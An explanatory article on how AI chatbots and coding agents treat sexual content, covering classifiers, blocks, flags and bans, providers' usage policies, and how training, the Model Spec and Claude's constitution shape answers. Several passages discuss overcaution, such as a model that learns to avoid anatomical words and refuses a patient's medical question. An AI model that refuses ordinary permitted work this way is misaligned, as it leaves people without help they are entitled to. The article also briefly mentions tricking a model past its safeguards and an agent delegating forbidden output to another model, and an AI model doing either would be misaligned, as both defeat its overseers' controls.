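# How AI chatbots and coding agents treat adult content in users' projects, and how the rules are enforced

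## What counts as adult content, and which systems examine a request

People bring sexual material to AI systems for many purposes. A novelist may ask a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, for a love scene. A translator may paste in an explicit chapter. A programmer may ask a coding agent to work on the checkout page of a site that sells pornography. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands over many steps.

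AI companies distinguish between adult subject matter, explicit output and illegal sexual content. Help with an adult shop's stock database involves the first, a request for pornography the second, and a request for sexual images of a child the third. The companies' responses also come from different systems. In a refusal, the model itself declines all or part of the request in its answer. In a block, software outside the model stops a request or cuts off an answer. A flag marks a request or an account for review or later action, often without notice to the user. A ban closes the account.

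### Three classes of content

Adult content is sexual material that involves adults and is meant for adults, whether in text, images, code or data. Explicit content is a narrower category that depicts sex acts or aims to arouse. A leaflet on contraception and a news report of a rape trial both mention sex, but neither is explicit.

Consensual adult material shows or describes adults who are fictional or who have agreed to appear. It includes lawful commercial pornography and most erotic fiction. Each AI company decides, on commercial and ethical grounds, whether to let its model produce such material. It states that decision in its usage policy, the contractual rules on what people may use the service for.

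Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, is sexual imagery of real people that someone has made or shared without their consent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* extends the term to AI-generated material and to tools designed to produce it. Whether an image is NCII depends on consent, which can't be determined from the image's appearance alone. The same nude photograph might be a model's paid work or a picture that a former partner stole.

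Sexual content involving minors includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the term that has largely replaced "child pornography". The category applies regardless of consent. Anthropic counts anyone under 18 as a minor in every jurisdiction, and its definition covers AI-generated material and fiction as well as records of real abuse. A contractual definition like this can cover material that is not criminal where the user lives.

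Policy and law make these distinctions, but the software that examines requests does not always do so. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filters on the OpenAI models that Microsoft offers through its Azure cloud service. It lists pornography, prostitution, nudity and child exploitation under a single category, "sexual", so a match does not show which kind of content triggered the filter.

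### Three kinds of involvement

What the user wants done with the material also matters. In the simplest case, the user describes a scene and the model generates the explicit content. The request may be short and mildly worded even when the answer is explicit.

Handling is different because the user supplies the material in the request and asks the model to edit, translate, summarise or tag it. The answer may or may not contain explicit text. A faithful translation of a sex scene would, while a tagging job might return only a genre label and a content warning. A system that examines only answers would therefore catch the translation but miss the tagging job, whereas one that examines only requests could catch both.

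Ordinary software for an adult business, such as a login page, payment form, search index or age check, need not contain anything sexual. A bookshop could use the same payment form. But a developer can move from requesting software to requesting generated content in one sentence, for example by asking for a product catalogue and sample descriptions to fill it. A request for code can also fall within the classes of content. Under Anthropic's wording, an app that undresses people in photographs falls with NCII because it is a tool designed to produce it.

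### The path of one request

Suppose a novelist pastes an explicit chapter into a writing app and asks for a translation. The app was built by a small company, called the operator, on a model run by a larger company, called the provider.

The usage policy is in place before the novelist types anything. Anthropic, for example, applies its policy both to the developers who build on Claude and to the end users of their products. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes two of the ways the policy takes effect. The policy guides the training of the model and the design of the software that looks for violations. By the time the novelist opens the app, training has already shaped how the model responds to sexual requests.

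The app then adds the novelist's message to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. These might describe the product as a tool for writing adult fiction, or tell the model to keep everything suitable for a general audience. The operator can also run its own checks. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service for text and images, and suggests using the results to filter content, send a request for review or intervene with an account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests restricting users to a limited set of prompts. An app with such checks could stop the chapter before the provider received it.

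The provider may run the message through an input classifier, a model that scores text or images for a category such as sexual content. On Azure, a prompt that scores at a level the filter is set to catch produces an error, and the novelist gets no translation. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that have been specially prompted or fine-tuned, and several can run at once, each detecting a particular type of harm. When a classifier flags a message, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt in real time to steer the answer instead of stopping it. Anthropic gives spam and malware as examples of harms it handles this way. It stops the response entirely only in "a narrow set of cases".

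Images that users upload to Anthropic's own products go through a further check. Software computes a hash of each image, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with databases of hashes of known CSAM. This can find copies of images that someone has already catalogued, but it does not analyse what a new image shows.

If the request gets through, the model reads it along with the rest of its context, which is all the text and images it receives at that step. It may translate the chapter, decline, or do something in between, such as translating the dialogue and summarising the sex. Declining is a refusal in the strict sense. It arrives as ordinary prose, so the software around the model can't distinguish it from any other answer.

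An output classifier may examine the translation as the model produces it. Many apps stream an answer, showing it piece by piece. In those apps, Azure's filter lets the text through until it detects something it has to stop, so the novelist might read a page and a half before the translation breaks off. Without streaming, Azure usually returns none of a filtered answer. If Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only record of this is an error note in the data sent to the app.

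This order is slightly simplified, since classifiers can run while the conversation continues. The steps described so far all happen during the exchange, but the ones that follow may happen later.

Microsoft monitors for abuse separately from its content filter. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, authorised employees may examine flagged prompts and answers when the automated result is too uncertain, and may confirm or correct it. At OpenAI, reviewers of flagged activity read the surrounding conversation and consider patterns of behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which covers threats of violence as well as other violations, explains that automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or find that it warrants a ban. For computer use and harmful cyber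 activity, Anthropic uses software to detect misuse that is visible only across many interactions. The software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole.

A flag can therefore outlast the conversation and affect the user's privacy. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may analyse flagged conversations on its consumer plans and use them to train the models that enforce its policy.

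The last step is action against the account. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or it may throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. OpenAI has a similar range of measures, and its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, adds measures against particular content, such as disabling sharing. In the novelist's case, the account with the provider belongs to the operator of the writing app. Anthropic advises operators to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules, so if the novelist loses access, the operator may well have made that decision. Anthropic also invites operators to attach a scrambled identifier for each user to their requests, so that it can trace a violation more precisely.

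### What the user can see

Users normally see any refusals, blocks that end the exchange, warnings and bans, but not the standing instructions, classifier scores, later reviews or most flags. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to a problem detected in ChatGPT with a warning or a blocked answer. It may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, and it bans accounts only "in a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI says it "may" notify the user of any enforcement action and the reasons for it.

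Even the visible events are easy to misread, partly because the companies use terms loosely. Anthropic's developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, distinguishes three events: a classifier interrupts the answer, the input fails a validation check, or the model declines in ordinary text. Yet the guide calls all three "refusals", and the software labels a classifier's interruption a "refusal" even though the model hasn't declined anything. A developer who counts these labels will count classifier interruptions and miss every case in which the model itself declined.

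The error "Output blocked by content filtering policy", which some Claude users see, is also misleading. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that such errors generally come from its efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing works, and do not reflect a judgement about propriety. An author who gets one while editing a sex scene is likely to blame the sex, but the scene may only have resembled a published text. Anthropic's usage policy also states that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

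A user can still get an answer when a request is blocked. Anthropic recommends that developers set up their software to send blocked requests to another Claude model automatically. In Anthropic's own apps, if a message to Opus 5, one of the Claude models, is flagged, it also goes to another model by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a setting that turns this off, so that the conversation pauses and the user chooses what to do.

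The company decides whether to tell users about such a switch. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, under criticism, had agreed to make visible the safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 users' requests about developing advanced language models, which had previously been hidden. The dispute did not involve sexual content, but it shows that a provider can alter its service without any sign in the conversation. A user who gets a tame or clumsy love scene therefore cannot tell from the text alone whether the model, the operator's instructions or a classifier made it so.

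### Files that a coding agent sends

A coding agent chooses which files to read, whereas a chatbot's user chooses what to paste. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's coding agent does this. When a user starts Claude Code in a folder, it gains access to the files in that folder and its subfolders. Given a task, it searches for relevant files, reads them, makes edits and runs tests, using what it learns at each step to guide the next. Its context includes the contents of the files it reads, the output of the commands it runs and any project instructions the user has saved for it.

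In *Claude Code Demystified*, for example, Eric asked the agent to add a priority feature to a small to-do program. Before writing any code, it read three of the program's files, and their full contents went into the conversation.

Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, but the model does not. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that the program sends prompts and model outputs over the network, and a prompt includes whatever the agent has gathered. In the web version, Anthropic's servers first clone the whole repository to a virtual machine.

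Explicit text can enter a coding agent's context even when the request isn't about it. For example, a developer might ask for a fix to the date format on a site for erotic stories. To make the fix, the agent may open a page template that contains a sample story, or run a test that prints a few database records. Explicit text is then in the context, where a classifier can examine it and the model can respond to it.

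A support reply on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that passes requests to several companies' models, makes the same point about cybersecurity. In the thread *Request blocked by Anthropic*, the reply attributes a user's blocked request to Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. It adds that the filter "checks the whole chat context and codebase", so even harmless messages can trigger a block. "Codebase" probably overstates the filter's reach, since a provider's filter can examine only what the editor sends. The rest fits Anthropic's own account of a related fault in Claude Code, where a safety filter can stop a routine check on one of the agent's actions because of something earlier in the conversation. Anthropic tells users that this is not a judgement on the action and that retrying will not help, because the same content will trigger the filter again. One of its remedies is to start a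 new conversation without that content, but on an adult project this works only until the agent opens the same file again.

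## What providers' usage policies say about sexual content

New usage policies from Anthropic and OpenAI took effect eight days apart in November 2026. Both forbid non-consensual intimate imagery and sexual content involving minors. Anthropic also forbids explicit material about consenting adults for every user, while OpenAI has no general rule against it.

### Anthropic's ban on explicit content

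Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, bans sexually explicit content under its universal standards. These standards apply to all users and uses, so a company that builds an app for adult fiction can't lift the ban for its own customers. Users may not depict or request sex acts, generate content related to sexual fetishes or fantasies, or engage in erotic chats. The ban also covers incest and bestiality.

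Read literally, this wording is broad. It covers requests, so a user can break the rule by asking, even if Claude declines. It doesn't mention purpose, so it covers both a love scene in a literary novel and a pornographic script. It also has no exception for fiction, education or medicine, although other parts of Anthropic's policy do include exceptions. The rule on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, and the section on surveillance exempts content moderation and journalism.

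A strict reader would infer that Anthropic meant to allow no exceptions for sexual content. A more lenient one would conclude from the heading, which refers to "sexually explicit" content, that the policy was never aimed at a clinic's page about painful intercourse. Both readings are possible because the policy doesn't define the term. How Claude draws the line depends on its training and on a separate document, Claude's constitution.

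A rule on prostitution also affects some adult businesses. It appears under the heading on illegal activity, but its wording isn't limited to places where prostitution is illegal. The neighbouring item on drugs, by contrast, covers only those who "illegally" produce or sell them. The owner of a licensed brothel in Nevada who wants a booking system therefore can't tell from the wording whether the prostitution rule applies.

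Anthropic relaxes its real-time safeguards for some customers through two programmes listed in its policy, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The policy lists no such programme for publishers or adult businesses.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

The policy has had five versions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, dates the first four to September 2023, June 6 and June 26, 2024, and September 2025.

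The oldest version, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), prohibited "pornographic content or content meant for sexual gratification", and gave descriptions of intercourse, sexual acts and fetishes as examples. Because this wording referred to purpose, someone writing a sex-education leaflet could argue that it was not meant to arouse. The policy also forbade using Anthropic's products "in connection with" the prohibited content, as well as to generate it, which arguably ruled out using Claude to build a payment page for a pornographic site.

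Anthropic dropped both phrases in the version of June 6, 2024, and replaced them with the four items on explicit content that are still in force, word for word. The change widened the rule on content, since a depiction of sex no longer had to be meant for gratification to fall under it. It also narrowed the rule on surrounding software, because the items describe depicting, requesting, generating and chatting, which don't include writing a payment form.

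The next major revision seems not to have changed the rules on sexual content. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) summarises some of the changes that took effect that September. It covers cybersecurity, political content, law enforcement and high-risk uses, and doesn't mention sex.

Related rules did change between June 2024 and November 2026. The 2024 version prohibited content "depicting sexual violence" and any depiction of child abuse. Anthropic's current version prohibits promoting, trivialising or glorifying sexual violence, and facilitating child abuse. A survivor's memoir that recounts an assault without explicit detail would have broken the older rule as written but doesn't break the current one. Other rules became stricter. Under the 2024 version, users could not "fetishize minors". The current version also forbids sexualising them and extends the ban to fiction and role-play.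 It also has a clause on NCII and the tools for making it, which the 2024 version lacked.

### The sentence about industries

In a sentence relevant to adult businesses, Anthropic also states in its current policy that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", provided that the use itself complies with the policy. Rijo, who compared this version with the September 2025 one on the day the new one took effect, describes the paragraph as new. The 2023 and June 2024 versions don't contain the sentence either, so it dates from the version that Anthropic published on October 8, 2026 and brought into force on November 12.

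Anthropic's wording distinguishes the customer's business from the task. A company that sells pornographic videos can ask Claude to write its payment form, because payment forms comply with the policy. Like any other customer, it can't ask for explicit descriptions of the videos. The wording names no industry, and Anthropic may not have had adult businesses in mind.

It also fits a wider change in how Anthropic drafts its rules. In 2024 Anthropic prohibited promoting payday loans and taking part in multi-level marketing, which are kinds of business. The current policy instead gives predatory lending and pyramid schemes as examples of deceptive or abusive practices.

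The practical change for adult companies is probably small. The June 2024 version had no rule against them as such, so the new sentence mostly confirms what they could already infer. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise describes most of the year's revisions as clarifications of existing rules. The confirmation is still useful to a developer who has to convince a cautious employer or client, but it doesn't oblige Claude to help.

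It also does not protect a developer whose coding agent goes beyond the permitted task. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do, so if the agent fills a product catalogue with explicit sample text, the breach counts as the developer's.

### OpenAI's narrower prohibitions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, forbid using its services for sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content. A section on young people prohibits CSAM, grooming, the sexualisation of children, sexual role-play involving minors, and exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual material. None of these clauses covers an explicit story about consenting adults, written for an adult reader.

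OpenAI's policy was stricter in 2023, when it disallowed adult content, adult industries and dating apps, with an exception for sex education and wellness. It excluded an industry by name, which Anthropic says its own policy doesn't do now. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29 of that year, already took the narrower approach and contained the clause on sexual violence and non-consensual content. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the newest changes concern the training of rival models, protections for minors, high-stakes uses, national security and services that resell access to models. None deals with consensual adult material.

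Even without a ban on pornography, ChatGPT can decline to write it, following the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. A user who then tricks the model into continuing breaks OpenAI's separate rule against circumventing its safeguards, even if the resulting erotic story is acceptable as content.

Two phrases are hard to apply to fiction. OpenAI prohibits using its services for "sexual violence", which it lists alongside terrorism and threats. In that context, the phrase most naturally means committing or encouraging such violence, but a crime novelist writing a rape scene can't be certain that depicting it is allowed. "Non-consensual intimate content" isn't limited to images, so it could also cover an explicit story about a real person.

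There is no general ban on adult fiction, so an operator can build an app for it without an exemption, but must keep minors away from the sexual material. OpenAI can grant individual partners exceptions to its prohibitions, but the example it gives is national security work. A company now needs advance approval to let outsiders use OpenAI's models directly, but not to use a model to run its own app's features.

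### Stricter rules for shops and advertisers

OpenAI is less permissive in its shopping features. Its *Commerce policies* (2026), updated on September 29, 2026, govern the product listings and merchants in those features and prohibit pornography and explicit sexual content. OpenAI may also remove a listing or restrict a merchant for any reason.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* go further, excluding adult content and services, including dating apps, adult companion apps and sexual health products. A condom manufacturer could therefore use an OpenAI model to write its inventory software and still be unable to advertise in ChatGPT. The commerce and advertising rules govern only what OpenAI shows to other people. Developers can check which document a rejection is based on, since a refused advertisement is not evidence that the usage policy forbids the product.

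### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Meta

Other companies have placed the line elsewhere. Their terms change too, so the dates matter.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 17, 2024 resembled Anthropic's 2023 wording. It prohibited sexually explicit content, such as material created for pornography or sexual gratification, and covered child sexual abuse and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in separate items. Google also reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. A novelist or teacher could cite this provision to argue for an exception, but Anthropic's text has no equivalent.

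xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, took a position closer to OpenAI's. Its Acceptable Use Policy of January 2, 2025 prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and the sexualisation or exploitation of children. It had no general ban on erotica about invented adults. The clause on likenesses didn't mention consent, so on its face it covered even a performer who wanted explicit images of herself.

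Microsoft's Services Agreement of September 30, 2025 covered its consumer products, including the Copilot chatbot. It barred users from publicly displaying pornography or using the services to share it. The rule is older than generative AI and fits a file-sharing service better than a private conversation with a model. Microsoft has separate terms for businesses that build on its AI services.

Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so anyone who accepts the licence can download and run them on their own computer. The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, prohibited sexual solicitation, sexual violence and the exploitation of children. It also prohibited illegally supplying obscene material to minors and omitting legally required age checks, but it had no general ban on pornography. Meta can't see what users type into a copy on their own computer, so it would have to learn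 of a violation from another source and then enforce the licence as a contract.

| Provider and date of policy | Consensual adult material | NCII | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Explicit content prohibited for all users | Prohibited, including tools for making it | Prohibited, including fiction and role-play |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No general ban; exposing minors to it prohibited | Prohibited, along with sexual violence | Prohibited, including role-play |
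| Google, December 2024 | Explicit content prohibited, with discretionary exceptions | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| xAI, January 2025 | No general ban | Pornographic likenesses of people prohibited | Prohibited |
| Microsoft (consumer services), September 2025 | Sharing or publicly displaying pornography prohibited | Not named; violating others' privacy prohibited | Exploiting or harming children prohibited |
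| Meta (Llama 3.1), July 2024 | No general ban; legally required age checks must be in place | Not named | Exploitation prohibited |

### The case for and against a general ban

Anthropic describes its usage policy as a balance between beneficial uses and potential harms, but gives no specific reason for banning explicit content. Separate clauses already forbid child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), so the general ban mostly adds a restriction on material about consenting adults. Anyone defending it has to show that a provider can't enforce the narrower bans well without it, or that consensual material causes enough trouble to justify a ban.

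The difficulty of judging age supports the first of these claims. The provider of a general chatbot doesn't know that a user is an adult unless it checks, and OpenAI depends more on such checks because it allows content that Anthropic forbids. A fictional character's age can also be unclear. In a long role-play, it may be vague, or the user may change it halfway through. If Claude writes no sex scenes at all, it doesn't have to judge whether a "student" in one is 17 or 19.

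Novelists can object that this burdens every adult writer because of a doubt about characters' ages that few manuscripts raise, and that a human editor who had that doubt would ask. The reply is that an editor usually knows the author, while a model has only the word of a stranger, who risks very little by lying. This reply is persuasive for open-ended role-play, but much less so for copy-editing a finished novel whose characters are plainly middle-aged.

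Consent raises a similar problem, because a story about "Anna from accounts" may concern an invented colleague or a real one. A general ban protects a real Anna without anyone having to check whether she exists, but it also blocks the many erotic stories that could not be about a living person. xAI's clause on likenesses shows that a company can protect real people and leave invented characters alone. Users will disguise real people with false names, but a disguise good enough to fool the model may also prevent readers from recognising the victim, which removes part of the harm. Photorealistic images are a harder case, since a generated face can resemble a real person whom the user never mentioned.

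A provider may also want to protect its reputation. It sells the same model to schools, banks and hospitals, and a screenshot of an explicit answer can circulate without the request that produced it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its advertising rules, which it says protect "user trust and brand safety".

Sex educators have good grounds to complain about rules on sexual content, because a cautious company tends to treat health information like pornography. OpenAI, for example, excludes advertisements for sexual health products. Anthropic's rule on content "related to" fetishes could, read strictly, cover a therapist's handout. Defenders of the ban can reply that a handout isn't explicit and that nobody intends to stop it. If so, Anthropic would lose little by adding an express exception. OpenAI's 2023 policy had one, though it excluded the adult industry altogether.

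Payment companies and app stores also put pressure on AI companies to restrict sexual content. Apple's App Store guidelines ban overtly sexual or pornographic material, so a company whose chatbot freely produced it could lose its place in the store. Since 2021 Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to confirm that the sites verify the age and identity of the people depicted. An AI company that sold erotica as part of a subscription might have to show that such rules don't apply to it.

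Adult businesses can argue that these rules concern the sale of pornography and don't justify refusing help with a stock database. Anthropic largely concedes this in its sentence on industries, but the concession doesn't extend to product descriptions, which are ordinary commercial text in this trade and may be explicit. For those, a business has to use another provider or an open-weight model. This is inconvenient for a large company and harder for a performer who runs her own site without technical staff.

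Free-expression groups have a broader concern that a few private companies can limit what millions of people write or sell. The American Civil Liberties Union raised a similar concern in 2023, when it asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's rules for adult sites. The usual reply is that a company may choose what its own product writes, and that an author it refuses can still write the text without it. That reply is fair while alternatives exist, as they do now, but it would be weaker if app stores and payment companies pushed every provider towards the same rule.

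These critics can cite Anthropic's treatment of political content as a precedent. The company used to prohibit all campaign and lobbying content. Anthropic says users reported that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, so in 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. In 2026, Rijo reports, it also removed the blanket rule against personalised targeting. Writers and educators could make the same argument about sexual content, and the policy already contains the narrower prohibitions they would need, on minors and consent. The comparison is limited, however, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers who do policy research, and it may not want to supply erotica even where nobody is deceived or harmed.

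## How models are trained and instructed to answer sexual requests

A usage policy sets rules for customers. A rule about sexual content affects the model's answers only if the company trains the model to follow it or includes it in the text the model reads. OpenAI publishes a long description of the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same in Claude's constitution. The two documents differ considerably on sexual content, and neither simply repeats its company's usage policy.

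### From a written rule to a trained habit

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a probable next piece of text, given everything in its context. Training changes which text is probable, so developers teach a model to refuse in much the same way as they teach it a polite tone or correct French.

Developers usually begin by training a model on example answers. People or other models write good replies to many requests, and the developers adjust the model until it tends to produce similar replies. If the examples include polite refusals of requests for pornography, the model learns to decline such requests, including many that were not in the examples.

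The next stage is preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to one request, and raters choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and its predictions serve as a score that the first model is trained to raise. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024), published with the Spec's first draft, describes the Spec as intended guidance for the researchers and trainers who do this work. A rater comparing an explicit love scene with a tamer version could consult the Spec to decide which to prefer.

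Training gives the model the rater's choice but not the reason for it. If raters keep choosing the tamer answer, the model may learn to avoid explicit scenes, or it may learn a cruder rule, such as to be cautious whenever anatomical words appear. Both rules fit the ratings, but the second would lead the model to refuse a patient's question about painful intercourse.

A newer method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, tries to teach the model the rules themselves. Developers show a model the relevant rules along with a request and record its reasoning and answer. They then train on those records with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model learns to recall and apply them. Anthropic also uses Claude to produce training material, having it write conversations to which the constitution is relevant and rank possible answers by how well they fit the constitution.

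After training, the last influence on an answer is the context, which includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's saved preferences and the conversation so far. These all change which answer is probable. An instruction to "keep everything suitable for a general audience" works because training has taught the model to follow instructions, and it doesn't disable any part of the program.

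### Why a rule does not always take effect

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models depart from the Spec. First, OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a newly relaxed rule on fiction could appear in the text before any model had learned it. Second, training can accidentally teach the wrong thing. Third, training can't cover every situation that arises among a very large number of users. Fourth, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail on unfamiliar requests, as with the model that has learned to avoid anatomical words.

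Answers also vary by chance, because most chat products choose partly at random among probable continuations. Two users who send the same borderline request can get different answers, so a single refusal or explicit answer is weak evidence of what the rules allow.

OpenAI tests how closely its models follow the Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), published with the February 2025 version, reported that adherence had improved significantly since the previous May but still had "significant room for growth". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a broader set of tests in March 2026. These tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a model reliably follows any single rule, such as the one on erotica.

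### The Model Spec's rules on sexual content

The first draft, from May 2024, had a rule against responding with "not safe for work" content, which it described as material unsuitable for a conversation in a professional setting, including erotica, extreme gore and slurs. Developers and users couldn't override this because it was a rule, not a default behaviour. This workplace standard is a poor fit for novelists, whose work may require sexual scenes.

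OpenAI replaced it in February 2025 with three categories, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Prohibited content is only sexual content involving minors. Restricted content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data. Sensitive content, which the model may produce in suitable circumstances, includes erotica and gore. The revision also put all the grounds on which OpenAI intends its models to refuse into one section, "Stay in bounds", so a refusal with no basis in that section is a mistake by OpenAI's own standard.

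The categories matter more when combined with the Spec's ranking of instructions. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Root rules hold in every conversation. Developers and users cannot change system rules either, but OpenAI can vary them through its own messages to the model. Despite its name, an operator's "system prompt" ranks only at the developer level.

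In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) placed the ban on sexual content involving minors at the root level and the rule on erotica at the system level. OpenAI could therefore relax the erotica rule for a particular product, such as the adult mode it has considered for ChatGPT, without changing the ban on content involving minors.

OpenAI's erotica rule barred the model from producing erotica, extreme gore, or portrayals of illegal or nonconsensual sex, except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such material is appropriate. The rule applied to text, sound and images. It is more helpful to a crime novelist than the usage policy's bare reference to "sexual violence", because under it, an artistic context can justify a rape scene.

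The exception for artistic contexts doesn't cover every request for fiction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the approved answer, the model declines to be explicit and offers a suggestive story instead, and OpenAI marks an explicit version as a violation. OpenAI didn't specify what more a request needs to qualify. A writer who supplies a plot, characters and half a manuscript has a better case than someone who types one line, but the text doesn't guarantee either of them an explicit scene.

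Factual questions about sex are easier to handle. In another OpenAI example, a user bluntly asks what happens during vaginal intercourse. The approved answer explains the biology, and OpenAI marks it as a violation to refuse the question as "erotic content."

The rule against sexual content involving minors has no artistic exception. The model must not write, develop or endorse such content, whether fictional or real, or suggest other ways to find it. It may still discuss the subject factually for education. It may also include non-graphic references in a person's account of abuse, so a survivor can get help with a statement about what happened.

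Later revisions dealt mostly with other matters. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18, which rule out sexualised role-play with them, among other things. The newest version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), also lists new guidance on memory, personalisation and oversight, the removal of most detailed style advice, and adjustments to "some behavioral defaults". It doesn't mention erotica, but a short note can omit small wording changes, so developers who rely on the 2025 exceptions should check them against the 2026 text.

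Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version left the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He also noted a new statement that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This could affect coding agents, which often hand parts of a job to other agents. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to write explicit text for a product catalogue shouldn't ask a second model to write it.

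### Writing a scene and translating one

The October 2025 Spec treated a request to write an explicit scene differently from a request to translate the user's own, even though the resulting text might be nearly the same. For example, a novelist who wants an explicit scene in Italian between two adults can ask the model to write one, or she can paste in her own English scene and ask for a translation.

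The first request falls under the rule on erotica. Without a convincing artistic context, the model should write the scene but leave out explicit detail. Asking for it in Italian makes no difference, because OpenAI applies the same rules to disallowed content in another language, in code or written backwards.

The second request falls under a separate allowance for transforming material the user supplied. The model should translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, format or correct the text, even if it would otherwise decline to produce such text. The allowance covers restricted and sensitive content but not prohibited content, so the model must refuse the translation if one of the characters is 16.

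The allowance also limits the model to what is in the user's text, so it can correct the grammar of a sex scene but can't make the scene more explicit or supply a missing page. The user must provide the text directly. The model may not use a title or web address to fetch explicit material to translate.

OpenAI argues that a translation gives someone who already has the text little additional power to do harm, and that many simpler tools could produce one anyway. The argument was evidently framed with dangerous information in mind, and it fits erotica imperfectly. Someone who reads both languages can do as much harm with a drug recipe in the original as in translation, but a translated sex scene can reach people who could not have read the original. However, a translator could always have done the same, and OpenAI would have to explain why a model should translate the rest of a lawful book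 but not its sex scenes.

The allowance also helps people who need to work with existing sexual material but don't want to create more. A moderation team can have the model label thousands of explicit posts, but the allowance doesn't cover a request for a hundred new ones to test the team's filter. OpenAI states that there is no "good cause" exception for supplying new material, even for research. This seems to conflict with the erotica rule, which allows for scientific contexts. One possible way to reconcile them is that a suitable context can make sensitive content permissible, but a good motive can't justify content that is still disallowed. A model deciding whether to write the hundred test posts could reasonably apply either rule.

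Files opened by a coding agent are another uncertain case. An attached document counts as supplied text, and in one of OpenAI's examples the model converts a PDF into a spreadsheet. But if the user only names a folder and the agent finds an explicit story inside it, the user has not obviously "directly provided" the story. A sensible reading would include files in the user's own project, because the reason for the allowance is that the user already has the content.

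### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published Claude's current constitution in January 2026. It wrote the document mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI says the Model Spec is mainly for human readers. The contents differ accordingly. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 revision of the Spec increased the difference.

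The constitution has a short list of hard constraints that no operator or user can lift, whatever reason they give. The list covers such things as help with weapons of mass destruction, and its only sexual item is generating child sexual abuse material. Explicit content about consenting adults isn't on the list, and the constitution has no section on erotica comparable to OpenAI's. It also has no general allowance for transforming text that the user supplies.

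Claude therefore uses its own judgement on most sexual requests, within Anthropic's policies and any more specific guidelines. The constitution says Claude should weigh the value of creative work against possible harm, and it criticises refusing to engage with fiction, assuming bad intent on thin evidence and moralising when nobody asked. These points support writing a frank love scene for a novelist, but the usage policy forbids explicit content for every user. Claude can follow both documents by writing about sex seriously and stopping short of explicit description. Exactly where it stops depends on its training, since no published rule specifies this.

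Operators and users can change much of Claude's behaviour. Claude is meant to treat an operator's instructions roughly like those of a fairly trusted employer, and to follow unusual ones if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. An operator can give Claude a persona, limit it to certain tasks or have it avoid a subject. Users start with somewhat less latitude, though they can ask for crude language or blunt criticism, and an operator can expand or restrict what they may change. Claude should scrutinise requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests to tighten it, so an operator should have little trouble excluding sexual content entirely.

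Anthropic prefers judgement to rules partly because it worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule, even where the rule serves no one, may learn a broader and worse lesson about what kind of assistant it is. For example, a model trained to refuse every mention of sex might become prudish or evasive with patients and teenagers who need plain facts. OpenAI counters that intelligence alone doesn't settle disputes over values, and that a public rule lets people tell whether a given behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

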